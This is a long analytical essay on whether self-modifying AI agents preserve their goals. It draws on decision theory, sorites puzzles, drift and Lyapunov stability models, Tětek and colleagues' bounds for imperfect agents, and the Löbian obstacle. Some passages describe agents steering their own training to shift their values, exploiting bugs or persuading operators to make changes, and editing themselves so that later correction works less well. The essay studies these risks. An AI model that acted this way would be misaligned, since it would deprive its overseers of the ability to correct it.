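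In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden holds that, for judging rationality, the relation between one person at two times is no different from the relation between two people. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. His view consists of two theses. The first, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes you ought to have at a time don't directly depend on the attitudes you have at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

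These theses seem to conflict with common sense, and Hedden gives two examples of the conflict. Fickle Frank is a physicist who adopts four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without getting new evidence. The physicists at a conference hold at least a dozen interpretations between them. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't, which suggests that people must agree with their earlier selves in a way that they needn't agree with one another. Hedden replies that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does all day, they would have to hold the same view. Frank's mistake, on this view, is to believe things that his evidence at the time doesn't support.

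Hedden's main argument uses cases in which personal identity is unclear. In one, a teletransporter in New York scans and destroys a woman's body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. Hedden points out that we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from her evidence without settling that dispute. Conditionalisation, by contrast, requires a duplicate's beliefs to depend on the original woman's only if they are the same person. A program that copies itself onto two machines would be in a similar position.

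Hedden expects people who meet his requirements at each moment to have generally coherent beliefs over time as a by-product. Evidence usually changes slowly, so beliefs that always fit the evidence will too. This is a reasonable account of why beliefs are stable, but it doesn't carry over to final goals unless something like evidence determines which final goals an agent should have. Frank's evidence can count against three of his four opinions, but nothing comparable counts against wanting paperclips on Monday or staples on Tuesday. *Time-Slice Rationality* deals only with beliefs, but Hedden's later book, as Lenman reports in *Reasons without Humans*, extends the claim to *all* requirements of rationality.

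Podgorski's *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016) disputes this, arguing that some requirements apply to processes, such as reasoning, that take time to complete. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there might be requirements on reasoning if they derive from more fundamental requirements on single moments. Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* (2019) gives a way to state the dispute. A requirement is irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it without breaking any requirement that applies at a moment.

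The agent with the staples breaks no requirement that applies at a single moment. It is therefore irrational only if switching goals breaks an irreducibly diachronic requirement, one that applies across time and doesn't follow from requirements on single moments. Hedden denies that any such requirements exist, and the money pump alone can't prove him wrong, since Christensen's couple also lose money though neither of them is irrational. Even if he is wrong, a requirement against switching goals would concern what an agent *ought* to do. It would not stop a memory fault or an engineer from replacing the agent's goals overnight.

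### The werewolf argument

Some people in online discussions of AI alignment connect coherence with lasting goals in a more practical way. They treat the losses a changing agent suffers as a motive for it to stop changing, and leave aside whether those losses are irrational.

Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, so they are like two agents fighting over one body and one bank account. Once human Alice is capable enough, she will chain up the werewolf, cure herself, or find some way to make the werewolf want what she wants. The werewolf has similar reasons to act against her. Alternatively, they might make a deal. If human Alice keeps turning on a switch that the werewolf keeps turning off, both waste effort, and both could do better by becoming a single agent whose goal gives some weight to what each of them wants.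 An unstable agent would therefore tend to become a stable one, because all its versions benefit from stability and disagree only about whose goal should last.

The argument gives a good reason to think that capable agents won't keep switching between known goals indefinitely. That is a much weaker conclusion than that an agent will keep the goals it has now. If the werewolf is stronger than human Alice, the werewolf's goals last. If they compromise, the new agent has goals that neither of them had. In both cases human Alice's goals have changed, and the agent's later stability preserves the change.

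Alice is also unusually well placed to prepare for her change. She knows when it will come and what the werewolf will want, and she may be able to buy a strong enough chain. A woman who wants to preserve her goals just as much will still change if she doesn't know she has been bitten, and so has no reason to buy a chain, or if she can't find one that is strong enough. A deal with the werewolf is also fragile unless one of them can enforce it, because whoever is in charge at the full moon may do better by breaking it.

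An agent might learn from its losses to take precautions, but those losses come only after it has changed, when a different version of it is doing the learning. For example, werewolf Alice may discover that human Alice wasted her money on chains and conclude that she ought to get rid of human Alice.

### Do intelligent systems have to be coherent at all?

Everything so far has assumed an agent with definite preferences at each moment. In a dispute active around 2023, a writer using the name DragonGod questioned whether real intelligent systems have such preferences. DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* informally defines a strongly coherent system as one with immutable final goals. More exactly, its decisions are well described as choosing whichever action maximises the expected value of a single fixed utility function.

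DragonGod argues that no human or other animal fits this description. Fear, play, friendship and love probably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but people value friendship for its own sake, not as a means of having descendants. DragonGod thinks it is more accurate to say that intelligent systems have values that influence their decisions in some contexts but not others, and that experience strengthens or weakens these values. DragonGod calls the post low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments to test it, such as checking whether AI systems become more coherent with longer training or greater scale.

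The opposing case begins with the claim that selection favors coherence. *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky's example of a system that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing an apple for nothing. A training process that rewards results will tend to remove such habits, and the system's many parts will increasingly act as if they served one utility function. The post also describes a population of simple replicators with random reflexes. Replicators whose reflexes happen to work together do better than those whose reflexes undo each other's work. Once coherent replicators exist, they begin to exploit the incoherent ones, which increases the pressure toward coherence. The post acknowledges that AI models face weaker pressure because they mostly train without rivals that could exploit them.

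A commenter on the post objects that coherence takes time. The commenter compares an agent that never makes an incoherent move and takes one unit of time per step with a hastier one that errs on 1 percent of steps but takes only 0.99 units. By the commenter's calculation, the hastier agent wins on average in tasks of up to 68 steps. The figure seems to come from that agent's chance of making no error, which is 0.99⁶⁸, or just over one half. In longer tasks it will probably make at least one error. Selection therefore favours coherence mainly where long chains of action matter or competitors punish mistakes.

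Even where the pressure is strong, it applies to only part of the definition of strong coherence, which requires a system to have one utility function and to keep it permanently. Selection against the apple trade penalises a system for losing apples. The system could avoid these losses by keeping its preferences fixed, but it could also foresee that its preferences will change and decline the first trade, as a sophisticated planner would. If training does fix a system's preferences, it fixes whichever ones earned high rewards in training, which may not be the ones it began with.

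Several replies to DragonGod take a middle position. One commenter suggests that agents will tend to remove the conflicts they notice among their values, but will never want to become maximisers of a single utility function, because that would require changes that go against those values. Such an agent could have few conflicts among its values and still acquire new ones. Someone who believes in being kind and not stealing may find that these values give little guidance on which charity to support, and adopt a general principle of doing the most good. She might then apply the principle only where it doesn't conflict with her older values. She could approve of this change based on the values she already had.

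Another commenter grants that agents with malleable values might not modify themselves, but argues that they could still build strongly coherent machines, as humans may be trying to do. DragonGod answers that nobody knows how to design such a machine to be capable, because people can make capable systems only through search processes such as training, which don't produce utility maximisers. The commenter replies that a determined builder could always wrap a mind in a loop that scores its plans against a fixed goal, even if the result was inefficient at first.

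Neither side offers measurements, and the dispute may depend on how the technology develops. If DragonGod is right, we can't infer lasting stability from present stability, because a system whose values shift with context and experience has no single set of goals to preserve. If the critics are right that such systems will build coherent successors, building one is itself an update. Someone would have to write the successor a fixed goal that its builder never had, and that goal would depend on which of the builder's values were most active at the time.

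## How can many acceptable changes add up to an unacceptable one?

The informal argument that an agent will keep its goals is an induction. If each successor has exactly the same goals as its predecessor, the thousandth has the same goals as the first. This works because "has exactly the same goals as" is a transitive relation, which means that if it holds between a first thing and a second, and between the second and a third, it also holds between the first and the third. "Was born before" is also transitive, but many relations, such as "lives next door to", are not.

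A realistic test of an update requires less than exact sameness. It might require that the successor's goals be close enough to the present ones, or that the present agent approve of the successor. Neither relation has to be transitive, so neither can replace sameness in the induction.

Suppose, first, that a test checks whether an agent's values stay close after each update. The agent originally values only paperclips, and we measure its drift by how many paperclips it would give up for one staple. This number starts at zero, and the test allows any update that changes it by no more than 0.01. Consecutive versions will agree about almost every trade, but after 100 updates the agent may value a staple as much as a paperclip, and after 1,000 it may give up ten paperclips for one staple. The test was precise and correctly applied, but it compared each version only with the one before, as did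 the test that let the paperclip target creep from 100 to 1,000.

### When each change also changes the judge

An update can also change the standards for approving the next one. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a sequel to the story of Gandhi and the pill. This time, Gandhi is offered $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only one percentage point. At 99 percent he would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives, so he takes the pill. He then gets the same offer again.

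Suppose that at every stage Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to five points less reluctant than he is now, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop at 95 percent. But the Gandhi at 95 percent decides whether to take the sixth, and he is happy to go down to 90. After 100 pills he has no reluctance left. The original would have been horrified by this final version, even though each version approved of the one it planned to become.

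The post suggests that Gandhi could bind himself, for example by handing his treasured belongings to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. He has to arrange this in advance, because once he is at 95 percent he would rather set the limit at 90.

Foresight could also stop the slide. The Gandhis in the post consider only where they hope to stop. Suppose instead that they all know there are 100 pills, and that each can predict what the later ones will do. They can then work backwards from the end:

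- A Gandhi with one to five points left will slide to zero, which is within his tolerance.
- A Gandhi at 6 sees that one more pill would take him all the way to zero, six points away, so he refuses it.
- Gandhis at 7 to 11 will therefore slide to 6 and stop there, and a Gandhi at 12 will refuse for the same reason as the one at 6.

The stopping points are the multiples of six, so the original Gandhi takes four pills and stops at 96. The realistic agents in Everitt and colleagues' theorem are similarly protected because they consider what their later policies will do before they accept a change. But this protection is fragile. If the Gandhi at 96 wrongly believes that he could take one more pill and stop, he will end up at 90, and sixteen such mistakes would take him to zero.

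### When the judge stays the same

A chain of acceptable changes can also end badly when nobody's standards change. The oldest example is the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap. If it always did, we could remove grains one at a time until only one was left and still have a heap.

"Still has its original goals" is vague in much the same way as "heap". Some philosophers believe there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, though nobody can discover what it is. If that is also true of goals, the agent loses its original goals at one particular update, but a reviewer could not tell that update from the ones before and after it.

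Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, turned this kind of case into a problem about choice. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting. He can't feel any difference between adjacent settings, so each week he prefers to take the money. At the top he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

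The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes his preferences as a loop. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Unlike Gandhi, he wants the same things in the last week as in the first. Engineers reviewing an AI system could be in his position if they compare each version only with the previous one. Each time they might find a real gain in ability and no detectable change in goals, yet end up with a system they would gladly trade for the original.

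### Does one of the steps have to be a mistake?

Quinn argued that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will want to go one setting further when he gets there. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a similar view. He argues that someone who abandons a plan to stop at setting 25 can expect to continue to the highest setting and regret it, which gives him a reason to keep to the plan.

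In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why the self-torturer should expect to keep going until the pain is unacceptable. If setting 26 is also acceptable, he could stop there with more money and no noticeable extra pain, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational. The objection is fair if he can rely on himself to stop in time, but Bratman's advice seems better for someone who can't.

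Others think the puzzle describes the choices wrongly. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that not every pair of adjacent settings can feel the same. They suppose that the self-torturer, whom they call Alice, records how she feels at each setting many times. At setting 10 she might report no discomfort 82 percent of the time and slight discomfort 18 percent of the time. At setting 11 the figures might be 81 and 19. If two settings feel the same only when their figures are identical, then "feels the same as" is transitive. If every adjacent pair felt the same, the highest setting would therefore feel like no current at all, which it doesn't. So at least one step must make a difference to how Alice feels, even if she can't detect it by comparing the two settings directly.

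That doesn't remove the loop, because a slight increase in pain may still seem well worth $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace the loop to a common short cut. When two options are similar in one respect, people ignore that respect and decide by another. For example, an employer might score three job applicants like this:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
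| Z | 4 | 2 |

She ignores one-point differences, and when the applicants differ by more than that in both respects, she goes by intelligence. She therefore prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of their greater experience, but prefers Z to X because Z is more intelligent. In experiments, the psychologist Amos Tversky got people to choose in loops like this. When he pointed it out, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

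Voorhoeve and Binmore's remedy is to compare every setting with a fixed baseline. Alice might judge that moving to setting 11 would be as good for her as receiving $60,000 at setting 0, and that she would pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, despite the $7.49 million that comes with it. Once every setting has a dollar value, ranking them can't produce a loop, so she can aim for the setting with the highest value. Each successor of a changing agent could likewise be compared with the original agent, but only if somebody has kept the original or an accurate record of its goals.

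Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that in some cases, no single step changes the trade-off from acceptable to unacceptable. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. The thousandth cigarette then involves the same trade-off as the first. A smoker who judges each one by its own risks and benefits must either smoke them all or smoke none, though smoking a few and then quitting seems sensible. Similarly, an agent might reasonably accept an update that offers a large improvement but has a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruining its goals. If it accepts 1,000 such updates, the chance that at least one ruins its goals is about 63 percent.

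They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. The self-torturer must stop before the highest setting, but he doesn't have to stop at any particular one. They support this with the case of Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at some fairly high setting. A trustworthy scientist offers him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain undetectably worse. It seems reasonable for Barry to accept, even if a self-torturer in the same pain ought to have stopped by then.

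The self-torturer ends at a setting that is unacceptable by his own standards. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that he also judges the series as a whole, and would never pick the last setting if he had to choose one from the full list. This is true even if, as Duncan MacIntosh argues in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), it isn't irrational to have preferences that form a loop, or to choose by them.

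For a changing agent, the main question in this dispute is whether a reviewer could find the bad update. If Voorhoeve and Binmore are right, some step makes things worse overall, and a careful comparison with the baseline would reveal it. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a reviewer who treats every update as Barry treats his injection could judge each one correctly and still allow a disaster. Their amnesiac self-torturer forgets the earlier steps and expects no later ones, so he seems reasonable every time he turns the dial, even though he is heading for the same result.

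### How fast can drift grow?

How far a run of small changes takes an agent depends largely on what each update does to the drift that is already there. Let *d*ₙ be the distance between the agent's original goals and its goals after *n* updates, and suppose that

*d*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *r* × *d*ₙ + *e*.

Here *e* is the most new drift that one update can add, and *r* is the factor by which an update can multiply existing drift. If *r* is below 1, there is a restoring force. An agent that starts with no drift will, after *n* updates, have drifted by at most

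*e* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

The sum in brackets is *n* if *r* is 1, and (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*) otherwise. With *e* = 0.01, the limits are:

| | 5 updates | 20 updates | 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | just under 0.1 |
| *r* = 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 |
| *r* = 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.33 | about 26 |

When *r* is 0.9, drift can never exceed *e*/(1 − *r*) = 0.1, because at that distance each update removes as much as it adds. The paperclip agent would never give up more than a tenth of a paperclip for a staple. When *r* is 1.05, it could end up giving 26 paperclips for a staple, which would in effect make it a staple maker. After five updates the three limits are almost the same, so the engineers might not be able to tell from a short trial which kind of agent they have built.

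Making each update twice as accurate, by halving *e*, halves every figure in the table, but if *r* is 1.05 the drift can still reach 26 after about 114 updates instead of 100. Gandhi's tolerance of five points corresponds to *r* = 1, and he reaches zero after 20 rounds of five pills. If each Gandhi also tolerated a tenth of the distance already covered, *r* would be 1.1 and he would reach zero after 12 rounds.

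An agent reaches these limits only if every update pushes it in the same direction. Suppose *r* is 1 and each update raises or lowers the value of a staple by 0.01, with equal probability. Most of the changes cancel out. The variances of independent changes add, so the typical distance from the start (the root mean square) after *n* updates is 0.01 × √*n*, which is 0.1 after 100 updates and 1 after 10,000. If every change went the same way, the distance would be 1 after 100 updates and 100 after 10,000.

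Real errors could easily have both a random part and a bias. If updates vary randomly by 0.01 and also have a bias of 0.001 in one direction, the two parts contribute 0.1 each after 100 updates. After 10,000, the bias contributes 10 and the random part only 1. An engineer who looked at the first few dozen updates might not detect the bias.

When *r* is 1, even unbiased errors add up without limit, because the typical distance grows in proportion to √*n*. If *r* is 1.05, random errors of 0.01 lead to a typical distance of about 4 after 100 updates, because each update magnifies the earlier errors. If *r* is 0.9, the typical distance settles near 0.02.

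### Can changes be safe alone but unsafe together?

Using a single value of *r* means treating all updates alike, but an agent may change in several ways, such as by retraining and by editing its own memory. Drift might shrink when any one kind of change is repeated but grow when different kinds are mixed.

Suppose the paperclip agent has two errors, *x* in how it values staples and *y* in how it values pins. An update of type *A* halves both errors but adds twice the original pin error to the staple error. As a matrix, *A* has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). An update of type *B* does the same with the errors swapped, so its matrix is the transpose of *A*, with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5).

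An agent that starts with errors (0, 1) and undergoes only type *A* updates goes to (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125). After 20 updates, both errors are below one ten-thousandth. Repeating *A* *n* times multiplies the starting errors by 0.5ⁿ times the matrix with rows (1, 4*n*) and (0, 1). Because 0.5ⁿ shrinks faster than 4*n* grows, every error approaches zero, and the same happens when only *B* is repeated.

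If the two types of update alternate, the errors go from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), then (1, 4.25), (9, 2.125) and (4.5, 19.06). Each update enlarges one error, which the next update then feeds into the other. In the long run, every pair of updates multiplies the errors by about 4.49, which is (4.5 + √20)/2, the larger eigenvalue of the combined matrix. After 20 updates, the errors are more than three million times as large as at the start.

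A switched system, which jumps between several rules, can be unstable even if each rule is stable by itself. Control engineers have long known this, and *Lyapunov Differential Equation Hierarchy and Polynomial Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (2019) states it as a basic fact about the field. The usual way to prove that a particular system is stable comes from the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It uses a function *V* that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, somewhat like the energy of a pendulum, which is lowest when the pendulum hangs still.

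*Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* (2023) sets out Lyapunov's theorem. If *V* never rises, the system is stable in Lyapunov's sense, meaning that it stays as close to the target as we like if it starts close enough. If *V* falls everywhere except at the target, a system that starts close enough also approaches the target over time.

Both *A* and *B* have functions of this kind. One function for *A* is the distance √(*x*² + (4*y*)²), which counts the pin error four times as heavily as the staple error. A type *A* update always reduces it by at least 19 percent. Swapping *x* and *y* gives one for *B*. But a type *B* update can make the function for *A* about eight times as large, so showing that each type is safe by its own measure doesn't show that a mixture is safe.

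A common Lyapunov function, a single *V* that every type of update reduces, would show this. *Flexible-step MPC for Switched Linear Systems with No Quadratic Common Lyapunov Function* (2024) defines one for systems that change in discrete steps, and requires *V* to grow without limit as the state moves away from the target. *A* and *B* have no such function, because it would have to fall at every update while the errors grew without limit. If an agent's updates did have one, its designers could let them happen in any order. *V* would measure the drift, and if every update reduced it by at least some fixed percentage, *r* would be below 1 for all of them. The target would also have to be the agent's original goals, since a common Lyapunov function can also show that a system converges on some other state.

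Designers who can't find a common function could restrict the order instead. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives an example of two rules that are unstable under arbitrary switching but stable when the system may switch only in certain regions. *On the asymptotic hyperstability of switched systems* (2013) shows that requiring the system to spend a minimum time under a stable rule can also be enough. For *A* and *B*, the errors shrink toward zero if each type runs at least five times in a row before switching. If each runs only four times, the errors grow by almost 1 percent with every round of eight updates.

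### Which features of an agent matter?

These figures are illustrations that suggest what to look for. The values of *r* and the two matrices don't come from measurements of any agent, and a real agent's goals may be too complicated to describe with one distance or two errors.

The most important feature is whether anything responds to how far the agent has moved from its *original* goals. A process that uses only the latest version and the proposed change has no information about earlier drift, so it could reduce that drift only by accident. Correcting drift reliably would require keeping track of the original goals, or of something that reliably stands in for them.

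The agent's influence over its own updates also matters. If engineers choose the updates without regard to the agent's present goals, existing drift may have little effect on new drift, and *r* would be close to 1. An agent that selects its own training material, or decides how much change to tolerate, could be in the worse case. Once it cared a little about staples, it might choose experiences that made it care more.

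Errors are more likely to cancel if they have unrelated causes. A hundred updates from the same flawed training method will probably have errors in the same direction, so they add up even if each is very small. When an agent is changed by several methods, engineers also need to know whether one method enlarges the errors left by another. They can't learn this by testing each method separately.

None of these features has to stay constant. Suppose *r* is 0.9 for the first 50 updates, and the agent's drift levels off just below 0.1. The fiftieth update removes whatever was pulling the agent back, and *r* rises to 1.05. The drift could reach about 3.2 by the hundredth update, even though it would have seemed unable to exceed 0.1 during the first 50.

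## What if the agent misjudges its changes or cannot verify its successor?

The theorem that agents preserve their goals applies only to perfect optimisers with perfect foresight. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak examine agents that fall slightly short of that standard and find that the damage depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes.

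### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek and colleagues use the same model as Everitt and colleagues, so a perfect future is again worth 10 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent can now be imperfect by some small amount ε in one of four ways:

- An ε-optimiser may choose an action whose expected value is up to ε below that of the best one.
- An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step.
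- An ε-ignorant agent has slightly wrong beliefs about what it will observe next. If ε is 0.01, it may give an event a probability of 0.51 when 0.50 would be correct.
- An ε-impatient agent discounts the future too heavily.

Misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents still optimise perfectly, but with a faulty utility function, belief or discount factor. Only the ε-optimiser makes choices that are poor by its own standards.

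Tětek and colleagues measure the damage at a later step by how much value the agent will lose from that step on, compared with what its original policy would achieve in the same situation. They don't discount this loss for the time that has already passed, because they want to assess it from the viewpoint of people alive at that step who share the original goals.

### How a small error now allows a large loss later

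For an ε-optimiser, Theorem 7 limits the expected loss at step *t* to the smaller of

ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ).

The second quantity is the value of a perfect future, which is the most the agent can lose. The first follows from discounting. If the agent's policy at step *t* will lose δ, the agent at step 1 discounts that loss to γᵗ⁻¹ × δ. The agent began as an ε-optimiser, so the discounted loss can't exceed ε, and δ can't exceed ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

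So the agent has a fixed allowance for error, measured in today's value. Because it gives distant events so little weight, a tiny allowance today permits a huge failure later. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the size of the permitted failure grows by about 11 percent at every step.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come very close to this limit. In their example, one of two actions is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Each policy in a long series hands over to the next. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the first 66 policies choose the good action, and every later policy chooses the worthless one.

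| Step | Most that an ε-optimiser can lose from here on | Loss of the agent in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

At step 1, everything from step 67 onwards is worth less than 0.01 in total. An agent with a margin of error of 0.01 may therefore treat a perfect future and a worthless one as equally good if they differ only after step 66.

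The agent behaves flawlessly until then, so nobody could detect the problem by watching it. Only the size of the permitted loss grows; errors do not compound the way they do when an agent that cares a little about staples chooses experiences that make it care more.

An ε-optimiser that could not modify itself would reach step 67 with its original decision procedure. By then, the consequences of its next action would be close enough for it to weigh them properly, so it would lose at most 0.01. Self-modification is dangerous here because the agent can replace the procedure that would have caught the mistake.

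How soon the limit reaches its maximum depends more on the agent's patience (γ) than on its accuracy. Making the agent more accurate, with ε a hundred times smaller, would delay the maximum from step 67 to step 111. With ε = 0.01, the maximum comes at step 9 if γ is 0.5 and at step 918 if γ is 0.99.

Theorem 7 also limits only the *expected* loss, so an agent can do far worse in an unlikely situation without having to wait. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that its first observation will be a red light, and it plans to adopt a useless policy if it sees one. It will then lose 9 of the 10 available, but the expected loss is only 0.009, which is within its allowance. (Tětek and colleagues give an example like this but attach the failure to the likely observation. That must be a slip, because the expected loss would then be almost 9.)

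The damage is at least reversible in principle. Tětek and colleagues show that restoring the original policy reduces performance by at most ε in any situation where that policy is still within ε of optimal. Someone would have to keep a copy of the policy and notice when to restore it.

### Errors that do not grow

The other imperfections also cause losses, but the limit on those losses is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. For example, an agent with a slightly wrong utility function still optimises that function perfectly. By the theorem for perfect optimisers, its later policies will serve that function as well as its first policy did. The function stays equally close to the correct one, so the loss can't grow.

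With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent misjudges the value of any plan by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. It may overrate a bad plan by that much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so the plan it chooses can be up to 0.2 worse than the best. The general limit is 2ε/(1 − γ).

For slightly wrong beliefs, the limit is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65 with the same numbers. It is higher because each prediction relies on the ones before it. If the agent's forecast for the next step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, its forecast for ten steps ahead has almost a 10 percent chance. But these errors build up only within a single forecast, so the new forecast the agent makes at step 67 is no less accurate than the one it made at step 1.

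Tětek and colleagues show that such errors don't cancel out even if they are random, because an agent tends to choose whatever it has overrated. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0.98, and the agent rates each of them 0.01 too high or too low at random. A quarter of the time it rates both at 0.99 and may take the worse one. If it always does, its expected loss is 0.02 × ¼ = 0.005 per step, or 0.05 in total, a quarter of the worst case.

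A constant limit can still be high. An agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 prefers seven perfect steps followed by nothing over seven empty steps followed by a perfect future, because it values them at about 5.2 and 4.8. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the true values are about 6.8 and 93.2. The agent loses most of the value it could have had in a single decision, without any self-modification.

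A real agent will have all these flaws at once. According to Theorem 14, which combines them, the limits add up. The loss can therefore grow exponentially if the agent's optimisation is even slightly imperfect, even when its goals and beliefs are exactly right.

### How much weight should the worst case carry?

Tětek and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that every imperfect agent will do this badly. The agent in their example fails as completely as the theorem allows. An ordinary ε-optimiser has no reason either to choose or to avoid the worst of the successors that seem equally good to it. The result is therefore a reason to doubt any guarantee based only on the agent being nearly optimal, but it gives no estimate of how often such agents fail.

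They suspect that loss would also grow exponentially in more realistic models of imperfect agents, but they haven't proved it. Their model puts a strict limit on each error, whereas a real agent might usually make tiny mistakes and occasionally a large one. The model also doesn't require the agent to know how inaccurate it is. An agent that knew might be more reluctant to modify itself, though it could make the same mistakes when reasoning about its own inaccuracy.

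The model also allows any modification at any time. Most agents have more limited powers, but Tětek and colleagues think an agent in a complex environment might achieve almost any change given enough time. It could exploit a bug, or persuade its operators to make a change it can't make itself.

The most important assumption is that nobody corrects the agent. An engineer who compared the sixty-sixth policy with the first and could tell they differed could prevent the whole loss. But an agent's own changes may make correction harder. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* warns that if an agent can edit what it can represent, how it learns or which edits it accepts, it can keep performing well in the short term while later corrections become less effective.

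How much the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care a thousand times less about step 67 than about step 1, they have lost almost nothing by their own standards. Tětek and colleagues think designers would more likely use discounting because plans for the distant future are too hard to compute. In that case, the designers would care about step 67 as much as the people alive at that step.

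### Asking for proof

The ε-optimiser fails because it does not examine closely enough what a successor will do before accepting it. A more cautious agent could accept only successors it can prove safe. There is good reason to want this high standard over a long trajectory. To have a 99 percent chance of getting through a million independent changes unharmed, an agent must keep the risk of each change to about one in a hundred million, and ordinary judgement is rarely that reliable.

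But the agent can't work out everything a more capable successor will do. If it could predict every move of a better chess program, it would already play as well as that program and would gain nothing by building it. It therefore has to trust the successor to use its greater ability to pursue the right goal, without knowing how it will do so. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines Vingean reflection as this kind of trust in a future self, and credits the concept to Fallenstein and Soares (2015). The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

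Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve building similar agents. The most straightforward way to build such an agent from formal logic runs into a problem they call the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a paperclip maker follows one rule: it takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action will leave at least 100 paperclips in existence. (A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them.) It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. It would like to reason as follows:

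1. The successor will act only if it has a proof in *T* that its action leaves at least 100 paperclips.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor's actions will leave at least 100 paperclips.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code, but it can't prove the second, even though it relies on *T* for every decision.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. He showed that, for a sentence *P*, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when *T* can already prove *P* itself.

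Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's proof relies on three conditions:

- If *T* proves a sentence, it also proves that it proves that sentence.
- *T* knows that its proofs can be combined: if □(*A* → *B*) and □*A*, then □*B*.
- *T* can prove that the first condition holds: if □*A*, then □□*A*.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be the sentence "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*". Now suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. It can then reason like this:

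1. If there is a proof of *S*, there is also a proof that *S* has a proof. Putting the two together gives a proof of *P*, so □*S* → □*P*.
2. Since □*P* → *P* by assumption, □*S* → *P*.
3. But □*S* → *P* is exactly what *S* states, so *T* has now proved *S*.
4. *T* therefore also proves □*S*, and by line 2 it proves *P*.

This is harmless if *P* is true. But the paperclip maker needs to trust its successor's proofs about *every* action, including disastrous ones. If *T* proved that all its own proofs were reliable, then by Löb's theorem it could prove any statement, including that melting down every paperclip leaves at least 100 of them, so its proofs would be worthless.

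In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver explains why self-modification makes verification especially hard. An agent that wants permission for one action has to vouch for only one conclusion, but an agent that delegates its decisions has to vouch in advance for every conclusion the other agent might reach. A machine that wants to rewrite itself can't do this even for the reasoning it used before the rewrite.

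### Why the approvals run out

An agent can verify a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. Let *T*₁ be a formal system *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₁ can complete the argument about the paperclips for a successor that uses *T*₀. In the same way, an agent that uses *T*₂, which adds the corresponding axiom to *T*₁, can verify a successor that uses *T*₁, and so on.

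But each successor then has to use a weaker system than its predecessor. An agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor with *T*₉₉, which can approve one with *T*₉₈. After 100 approvals the agent is left with *T*₀, which it can't use to approve a successor with any system in the series. It must then stop modifying itself or lower its standards.

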